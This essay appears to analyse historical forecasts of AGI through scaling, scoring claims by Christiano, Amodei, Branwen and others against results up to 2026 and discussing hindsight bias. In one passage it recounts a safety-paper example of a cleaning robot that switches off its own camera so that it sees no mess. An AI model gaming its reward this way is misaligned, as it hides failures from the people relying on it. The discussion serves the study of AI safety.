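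One reason he took it seriously was that, over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think. He guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way for AGI to work, could easily have assigned a 10 to 20 percent probability to much the same group of methods.

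Most of the essay concerns what follows from a chance of that size. Christiano guessed that an hour of safety research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI came within 15 years, because there would be less time for others to do the work. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance of prosaic AGI within that time and a 90 percent chance of some other AGI later:

early and prosaic: 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

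later, by another route: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The unlikely case then deserves slightly more than half the effort. It was also unusually easy to study, because researchers could already run the kind of program that worried them.

Christiano knew that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AGI probably couldn't be made safe. He answered that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, and that if they were right, the world needed to know, because developers would then have to agree to hold back. This disagreement was separate from the one about forecasts, since both sides could accept the same probability of prosaic AGI and still disagree about whether to work on making it safe.

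Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether scale could replace insight. Christiano hoped to build a capable system safely by combining many weaker ones. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote that he did not see how many "little not-so-bright agents" could add up to powerful understanding, unless they were in effect running an AGI program they did not understand. Christiano replied that unsafe behavior has specific causes in how a system is optimized, and that he wanted to add capability without introducing them.

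Christiano also did not foresee the role of text. He thought prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, and his main example was an automated company trained to maximize profit.

He had also helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), the paper that made such worries respectable in machine learning. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five practical problems that could cause accidents in machine learning systems. Many of their examples involve a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess.

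"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses accidents in general and deliberately avoids relying on extreme scenarios. It is therefore good evidence that its authors expected learned systems to become powerful enough to cause harm, but it contains no forecast that such systems would lead to AGI.

### Turchin's extrapolations

By late 2018 there was much more to extrapolate from, and Alexey Turchin cited both OpenAI's compute study and Sutskever's talk. He argued that people should estimate the earliest time when AI could plausibly become dangerous, rather than the date by which there is an even chance that it has, just as an engineer inspecting a bridge wants to know when it could first collapse. He concluded that this earliest time was within the coming decade.

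Turchin's best evidence was the growth in network size. Google's largest network had grown from about a billion parameters in 2012 to about 130 billion in 2016, and he projected 100 trillion, the number of connections in a brain, by around 2024. The trend had already broken by the time of GPT-3, which had only about 35 percent more parameters than Google's 2016 network. This comparison understates the progress because GPT-3, unlike Google's network, used all its parameters for every word. For training data, Turchin suggested 100,000 hours of video, roughly what a child sees by the age of 12.

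He replied to Yudkowsky's point about a crucial idea that, if ideas come at random, ten times as many researchers should find the missing one ten times sooner. He admitted that new ideas become harder to find, but most of the ideas people were testing in deep learning dated from the 1990s or earlier and had needed faster computers. Moravec gave his critics a similar reply.

Other parts of the paper are much less convincing. Turchin included a 1960 formula in which the human population becomes infinite in November 2026, and an estimate based only on the 67 years that had passed since AI research began. He seems to have hoped that several weak methods would support one another because they gave similar dates, but dates can agree by chance, especially when an author chooses which methods to include.

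He was also less committed to large networks than his charts suggest. He thought they would probably either be "just building blocks of more complex systems" or be replaced by a completely new principle of machine learning.

### What each majority lacked

Anyone who expected the scaling path had to believe both that AGI was worth planning for and that existing methods might produce it. Most risk writers held the first belief, and most machine learning researchers knew the methods well, but few people in either group held both beliefs.

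Each group had a respectable reason. Researchers saw their networks fail every day and had learned to distrust anyone who promised AGI. Risk writers wanted an AI that people could understand before they switched it on, and neural networks were the least promising way to get one. Their distance from the laboratories probably mattered too. Turchin observed that futurists began to react to the success of neural networks only in 2014 or 2015, two or three years after AlexNet.

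The exceptions were often people who belonged to both groups. Legg worried about extinction while working on learning algorithms. Amodei wrote about accidents in the same years he was noticing the effects of scale, and Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017. But belonging to both groups was not enough to predict which kind of training would matter. Apart from Shakirov, the dissenters of 2015 and 2016 mostly focused on rewards or simulated worlds, and bloggers such as Alexander considered text only after GPT-2.

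Yudkowsky said in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected this approach to go, while Cannell came to see the success of scaling as the best confirmation of his 2015 essay.

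## How much of the forecast has come true?

GPT-3 is now six and a half years old, and there are enough results to score each of the five claims.

| Claim | Result by December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Right: the largest known training run took about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 | How much of the credit belongs to better methods |
| Networks | Right so far: large trained networks lead on nearly every general test | Whether they can keep learning once in use |
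| Regular gains | Right for the loss, which OpenAI predicted in advance for GPT-4 | Whether later kinds of training follow an equally simple rule |
| Text | Right as the starting point, wrong if text alone was supposed to be enough | How much each stage of training contributes |
| General AI | Partly right: the systems do a very wide range of work, some of it beyond what any person had managed | Work that needs judgement and has no clear test of success |

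The claims about text and general AI need the most explanation.

### What the systems can do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is as accurate as it could be. There was no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

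Nobody could read all 17 million lines of the proof, but a sceptic only needs to know that its final theorem really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program does not accept false steps. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, settled both points the next day. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them took just over three minutes. He ran his checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, but he published the files, so anyone can repeat the checks without it.

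The proof counts against the view that networks only interpolate between examples they have seen, because no proof of the hypothesis existed for Claude to learn from. A defender of that view could reply that Claude combined known techniques, and mathematicians have not yet explained which of the proof's ideas are new. Branwen guessed in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that mathematics might be the next surprise, because language models could already write code and reason in steps.

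But mathematics suits language models unusually well because a program can check the answer. An expert also worked with Claude on the proof, so the proof is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

Research inside an AI company is a messier test. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, finish the work researchers give them without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the rate varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

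Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models. They also probably keep back the tasks they think are hopeless, so the agents could do less than 46 percent of all research tasks of that length. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had compared its system to a research intern, who carries out well-defined tasks while people decide what is worth pursuing.

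Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures like these with forecasts based on benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark trend implied that agents could handle tasks 33 times as long as those they actually handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they handle at Google. Some gap was likely, because benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, which much real work lacks, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts about jobs.

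Benchmarks are still the only way to follow progress over many years. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models released years apart. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year. The best score rose from 136.6 to 154.0 in the fourteen months to November 2025, a gain that would have taken almost three years at the slower rate.

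This looks like strong evidence that reasoning made the difference, but the timing doesn't match exactly. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Either that date is slightly off or something else helped too. Epoch AI also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

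METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, included some tasks of that kind in a study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's staff routinely design evaluations, and a system that cannot do this at all still falls short of AGI.

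### What developers added to text prediction

None of these systems is a pure text predictor. A model that has only been pretrained just continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

The first major addition was training on human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices:

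P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A over B 88 percent of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others developed this method in 2017 for simulated robots and video games.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied training with human feedback to GPT-3 in 2022. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Even for the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI then used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

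Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human judge with a program. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. In a simple version of the method, each attempt earns 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the average, which here is 0.25:

right attempts: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong attempts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

It then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight attempts fail, the numbers are all zero and the model learns nothing.

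In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this on a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its answers became much longer, because attempts that worked through more steps and checked them tended to succeed. Longer answers also let a model use more computation on a hard question.

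Tools and images needed less new theory. To use a tool, the model writes a command, such as a web search or a short program, and ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the model's input. For images, software cuts a picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers like the one that represents a token, so the same network can process both images and text.

Supporters of scaling foresaw most of these additions. The GPT-3 paper suggested human judgements, images and reinforcement learning, and Brockman suggested written reasoning in 2019.

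### Does this confirm the hypothesis or amend it?

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he still held the hypothesis in his old memo, which covered reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. He said that reinforcement learning now scales just as pretraining did, with each tenfold increase in training adding about the same number of points on mathematics contests and many other tasks. He expects training on a wider range of tasks to help models generalize, as training on a wider range of text did for GPT-2. Reinforcement learning has already moved from contest problems to code and is now spreading to other work.

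Patel objected that reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, had no publicly known scaling law. But Khatri and colleagues had published a candidate in October 2025, based on more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Their curve is S-shaped, so performance levels off at a ceiling, and some training methods had a higher ceiling than others. In Baidu's experiments with word prediction, by contrast, a better design had lowered the error without changing how fast it fell with scale. The choice of method may therefore matter more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, which would support people who say new ideas were necessary.

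Patel also asked why companies build special practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, when a person picks up such skills on the job. Amodei answered that the aim is to get models to generalize, so that they do not need to practise every skill. He admitted that the amount of data they need is a puzzle, and guessed that training falls somewhere between human learning and the evolution that produced the human brain.

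Amodei has the stronger argument about the wording of the scaling hypothesis, because the hypothesis does not require the data to be text. The narrower idea that predicting text would be enough needs amending. But pretraining makes the later stages possible. An untrained network that picked tokens at random from a list of 50,000 would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 10^14 attempts. It would almost never receive a reward, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. A pretrained model gives the right answer often enough to start improving from those rewards.

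Before OpenAI's leaders gave text much weight, they expected AGI to come from self-play. Reinforcement learning has become central again, but the models are first trained on most of what people have written, and they then practise mostly on problems with known answers instead of playing each other. Labs also use far more reinforcement learning than they once did. LeCun once compared it to the cherry on a cake, but xAI says Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

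### The doubters since 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report that surveyed 475 people, mostly at universities. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, language models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably few respondents expected so soon. But the survey result depends heavily on what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. Those who meant ever larger text predictors, with nothing added, may well have been right.

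Sutskever's doubts carry more weight because he had argued for compute so early. In November 2025 he told Patel that an age of research from 2012 to 2020 had been followed by an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and that another age of research was beginning. He thought models a hundred times larger would be better but would not transform what AI can do. His main complaint was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins, but is less promising as an engineer than a student who did well after 100 hours. He later clarified that he did not expect progress to stall, only that something important would still be missing. He also runs a company that is betting on new research and has far less computing power than its rivals.

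A year later, part of this looks right. Better methods have produced most of the recent gains, if Kaplan's account holds for other companies too, and METR's results on judgement fit Sutskever's student well. However, the new methods have mostly been improvements to language models, not the different way of learning that he has in mind. Progress has also sped up. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive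 self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

LeCun has changed his view the least. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds models that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. These models predict a simplified description of what happens next instead of every pixel, which avoids the blur caused by averaging possible futures. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that language models were a dead end for reaching superintelligence. Language models still lead on general tests, but those tests measure little of the physical understanding he thinks they lack, so the scores do not show that he is wrong.

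One of LeCun's older arguments has fared worse. He argued that if each step has a small chance of going wrong, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain a mistake, which is the same arithmetic as in janus's 100-step task. The argument assumes that no one catches the mistakes. With one mistake per million lines, a proof of 17 million lines would be free of mistakes about once in 24 million tries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists anyway, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the author can try again.

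His argument still largely holds where nothing catches them, and Amodei's remaining doubts are about the same kind of work. Amodei told Patel he was about 90 percent sure that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Apart from wars and other disruptions, his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would manage those too, because what they learn from checkable tasks already carries over to others.

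## Was it good reasoning or luck?

Most of the forecast has come at least partly true, but that alone does not show that the people who made it understood something others had missed. The table shows who held which claims. "Documented" means a statement of the claim from before GPT-3 survives, "recalled" means someone said afterwards that they had believed the claim, and "absent" means neither has turned up.

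| | Compute | Networks | Regular gains | Text | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented |
| Legg | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented |
| Mahoney | Absent | Absent | Absent | Documented | Documented |
| Cannell | Documented | Documented | Absent | Absent | Documented |
| Shakirov | Absent | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
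| Christiano | Documented | Documented | Absent | Absent | Documented |
| Sutton | Documented | Documented | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Baidu's scaling researchers | Documented | Absent | Documented | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI's leaders | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent | Documented |
| GPT-2's developers | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Absent |
| Amodei | Documented | Recalled | Documented | Recalled | Recalled |
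| Branwen | Recalled | Recalled | Absent | Absent | Recalled |

No one is documented as making all five claims, though three rows of the table have four. OpenAI's leaders did not make the claim about text, and the developers of GPT-2 wrote about text without forecasting AGI. Sutskever belongs to both groups, but no known document of his combines the claim about text with a forecast of AGI.

Amodei is the only person with an entry in every column, but three of his five entries depend on his memory. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with him about many things, wrote in 2021 that Amodei had "clearly called it in advance". That supports Amodei's account, although Yudkowsky didn't cite a document.

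The table also doesn't show how sure people were. Christiano gave his version of the claim about networks a probability of just over 10 percent, so he thought it was unlikely.

### How many people were guessing?

If a hundred confident technologists had each tossed a coin for each of the five claims, about three would have got all five right and about sixteen would have got exactly four. Most researchers considered the real claims less likely than coin tosses, so lucky guesses would have been rarer. But a great many people have had a favorite route to AGI, so some could still have been right by luck.

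Others backed different approaches as firmly as OpenAI backed scaling, and failed. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that researchers could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project for a planned billion euros in funding, but it ended in 2023 without such a brain. Cyc's staff spent decades writing down common sense by hand. If either approach had worked, people would now be praising its founders for ignoring the doubters.

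Even a bet on computing power could go wrong. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls a strong interest in automated architecture search, in which computers try out many network designs so that human experts don't have to. This also used compute to improve performance, but enlarging a standard network worked better, and Branwen now calls that research a waste of compute. The same essay mentions older papers that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the computing power to make it work, and few people remember the researchers who wrote them.

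### What is one correct forecast worth?

Imagine that a forecaster gave the scaling path a 50 percent chance and the rest of the field gave it 5 percent. (The second number is invented, because nobody surveyed the field on this.) Before the result, a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the forecaster has real insight, meaning that the forecaster's odds are the right ones and the field's are wrong. After the forecast comes true, that chance becomes

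(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

Now the forecaster makes another claim, again at 50 percent against the field's 5. The reader should give it

0.53 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29

Before the first success, the same calculation would have given about 10 percent. That success therefore makes the new claim about three times as likely to be right, but the claim will probably still fail.

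The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If the reader had thought there was only a 1 percent chance of insight, one success would have raised it to 9 percent. Selection matters here. Suppose twenty people each back a different idea at 50 percent, and the field is right to give each idea 5 percent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If twenty people make equally convincing predictions and one turns out to be right, someone who hears only about that one will probably start with too high an estimate of the chance that it came from good reasoning, because they haven't counted the other nineteen.

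How much a success counts in a forecaster's favor also depends on their confidence. If the forecaster gave the outcome a 50 percent chance and someone else gave it 5 percent, the success favors the forecaster by ten to one. If the forecaster gave it about 10 percent, as Christiano did, the ratio would be only about two to one.

### Amodei's even odds

Amodei remembers holding a position close to the invented forecaster's. He told Patel in early 2026 that scaling had been "a 50/50 thing" for him in 2019, and that he had claimed only that it was much more likely than anyone thought. Someone who gives even odds expects to be wrong half the time, so one success cannot show whether those odds were well judged.

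In 2023 he told Patel that he had been wrong about most theoretical questions, and that being right about 10 percent of things puts a person well ahead of many others. For example, he had not expected human ability to vary so widely, or models to reach the human range at such different times in different skills. The models of 2023 could write a page without using the letter E but made silly mistakes in simple proofs. He also said that his obsession with scaling "may just have been random".

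These admissions make the 50 percent more believable, since someone trying to improve their reputation would probably have chosen a higher number. They also show that Amodei was extending a pattern without a theory behind it, since he said that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why scaling works so smoothly. That can still be good reasoning, as it was when Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles long before anyone understood gravity.

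### What memory does to a forecast

Psychologists distinguish three forms of hindsight bias. As *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* explains, people may misremember their earlier judgement, see the outcome as inevitable, or believe they could have foreseen it. Each can occur without the others.

All three are possible in accounts of GPT-3. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he formed his view of scaling between 2014 and 2017, but in 2026 he spoke of first seeing it in 2019. He may have meant language models the second time, but it is still unclear how much he believed in 2017. Branwen reported that within half a year of GPT-3, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along and it was an obvious extrapolation. Branwen himself said the development was easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people. His claim has a similar weakness,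 because in 2015 it was hard to know who the right people were.

Failure changes memory too. *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (2009) followed people who were trying to start businesses. Those who gave up remembered their original odds of success as an average of 18.5 percentage points lower than they had reported at the time. People who backed a failed route to AGI may likewise remember having had doubts, which makes failed bets even harder to count. The study did not test whether success inflates remembered odds. As an illustration, if it did so by the same amount, Amodei's 50 percent would have been about 32 percent, and his success would count six to one instead of ten to one.

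Hindsight bias can weaken or grow. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler found that people's estimates came down again when they first judged with hindsight and were then told to judge from foresight. Roese and Vohs write that considering other explanations for an outcome can also reduce the bias, but they warn that new ways of visualizing data may make it worse. Scaling-law charts are particularly prone to this, because a straight line looks as if it could only have continued. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that somebody can always draw a straight line in hindsight, once they know which graph to draw.

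### "No, but"

He was writing in the comments on a September 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would advance. The transcript appeared online that November. Christiano thought GPT-3 was much closer to what he would have expected than to what Yudkowsky would have expected. Yudkowsky replied that saying this in retrospect was not enough. Christiano had himself written that nobody could tell who had been caught out unless people stated predictions in advance.

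Another participant, Matthew Barnett, then posted a graph of scores on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction. GPT-3 was only about one or two years ahead of the trend, so he did not find it very surprising.

Branwen answered that the score had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact, because people cared about abilities and nobody could say which abilities would come with which score. Branwen asked for a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 both what a model with 1.5 billion parameters could do and that few-shot learning would appear when models grew at least another tenfold.

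Barnett answered no, but said the question was far more specific than whether models would reach GPT-3's measured performance, and that people rarely make such specific predictions about anything. He also pointed out that people who trust trends had not predicted that GPT-3's abilities were impossible, so the result did not refute them.

That defense is fair, but it leaves little to take credit for. A forecast of the Penn Treebank score would have been correct, but it would have told a reader in 2018 almost nothing about what was coming. Edouard Harris, who also took part, thought that predicting abilities from size would have been enormously valuable, so if nobody was doing it, it was probably too hard. He acknowledged that OpenAI had made a rough prediction of this kind by betting heavily on a large improvement.

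Some abilities were easier to forecast. In January 2020 Google's researchers reported that people's ratings of how sensible and specific their chatbot Meena's replies were increased almost linearly as its perplexity fell. Barnett cited this as an example of a test that matters to people and still follows the trend.

Later research helps explain why some abilities were so hard to predict. Amodei told Patel that a model's probability of giving the right answer to a sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it answers correctly. A tester who records only right and wrong answers sees no progress during that time. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found another obstacle in multiple-choice tests, where the score also depends on the probability a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model raises its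 probability for the right option from 30 to 40 percent. It gets the question right if the other three options have 20 percent each, but not if one of them has 45 percent.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) had more success. It fitted curves to 47 weaker models and used the curves to predict the results of 30 stronger ones, including their performance on abilities that seem to appear suddenly. It also published predictions for models that did not exist yet. Nobody could have done this in 2018, because there were only a handful of language models to compare. It would therefore be unfair to blame anyone for not forecasting GPT-3's arithmetic, and nobody can claim to have forecast it.

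### The case for skill

The people who came closest kept testing their ideas. Amodei tried the same changes in several fields and kept finding the same pattern. He told Patel that most researchers looked at their problem "vertically instead of horizontally", meaning that they tried to solve it rather than ask what it had in common with others. A fluke in speech recognition would probably not have appeared again in Dota and robotics. The evidence for a pattern across fields doesn't depend only on his memory, because Baidu's researchers published regular gains in four fields in 2017.

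OpenAI's founders also gave up a lot of money. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year and raised this by $100,000 the day after it launched. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. But they did so when Sutskever still thought that ideas mattered more than large clusters, so their choice shows that they believed in OpenAI's mission, not in scaling. Sutskever's 2017 request for 5,000 GPUs, published by OpenAI, is better evidence that he believed in scaling. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year.

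Forecasts made after 2020 are the best test, because someone who had only been lucky would probably not keep being right. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss in advance. Amodei forecast in 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and he says this happened at Anthropic and some other places, but not everywhere. He told Patel that progress since 2023 had been roughly what he expected, give or take a year or two, except that he might not have predicted that coding would lead.

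Experienced forecasters without this background did worse. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes a competition in the summer of 2021 that gave professional forecasters access to experts, plenty of evidence and a cash incentive. In early 2023, GPT-4 exceeded their consensus forecast for 2025 on the one measure with available results.

The record is still mixed. Sutskever missed most of his short-term predictions from 2017. In a 2022 essay, Branwen correctly predicted that AI-generated video and music would improve quickly. He also predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by adversarial examples, but no one had shown this by 2025.

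Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate produced another useful test, because both gave odds that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, who trusted trends, settled on about 8 percent, the same as the forecasting site Metaculus. Yudkowsky, who expected surprises, said at least 16 percent. Language models reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which is evidence of about two to one in Yudkowsky's favor. Neither man expected it, and one result of that size is weak evidence about whose method is better. Christiano calculated that if he gave 4 percent and Yudkowsky gave 12 percent on each of eight such questions, and none of the eight events happened, the evidence would still favor him by only two to one.

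### The case for the majority

In mid-2017, a careful researcher had little reason to expect the scaling path. The transformer was brand new, and the best evidence for text prediction was still the sentiment neuron. Baidu's measurements that December made text look like the area that gained least from more data. Researchers had also seen many confident predictions about AGI fail.

Amodei concedes much of this. He told Patel that a few years earlier, someone could plausibly have argued that models would hit a wall because they couldn't reason or program, though he hadn't believed it himself. He also said that "we're a little bit lucky" that predicting the next word brings so many other abilities with it, and that nothing guaranteed it. He has the best claim to have seen this coming, so his view that luck played a part makes it hard to call others careless for missing it.

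The doubt that nostalgebraist raised in 2021, about whether anyone could afford a good enough text predictor, carried even more weight in 2017.

Doubt was therefore reasonable in 2017, and a probability of 5 percent would have been easy to defend. It was harder to defend by January 2020, because GPT-2 had learned tasks it wasn't trained for and OpenAI had published scaling laws that showed no sign of levelling off. A researcher could still doubt that this would lead to AGI, but could not reasonably be sure that the next model would disappoint. Many people made a mistake of reasoning, rather than having bad luck, when they stayed as confident as they had been in 2017 despite the new evidence.

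### Did the forecasters make it come true?

OpenAI's leaders could also act on their forecast. If they convinced investors that larger networks would work, they could buy the computers to train one, and a good result would bring in more money. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls this "a virtuous cycle". When Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year, he was stating a plan as well as a prediction.

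The claim about compute deserves less credit because OpenAI and later its competitors chose to spend more, whereas Moravec could only watch prices fall. Forecasts that cost would stop progress could also fail because of such choices. *The Scaling Hypothesis* repeats a story told by the physicist Edward Teller. In 1939 Niels Bohr said that separating the uranium for an atomic bomb would mean turning the country into a gigantic factory. When he came to Los Alamos years later, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. Bohr understood the cost but underestimated how much people would pay, as Pesenti did with AI.

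But money could not make the loss keep falling. If the curve had flattened at 10 billion parameters, OpenAI would have had an expensive model and no successor. OpenAI's work on Dota and robotics offers a rough comparison. Its leaders believed in self-play at least as strongly as in text, and they gave both projects people and computers for years. Both produced impressive results, but only OpenAI's work on text, done with the same ambition and much of the same hardware, led to a general system.

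The forecasters probably caused a model of GPT-3's size to be trained sooner. Without OpenAI, somebody at Google would likely have trained one eventually, since Google had the transformer and more chips. But five months after GPT-3, no other model had come near it, and its success showed every other laboratory that money spent on such a model would not be wasted.
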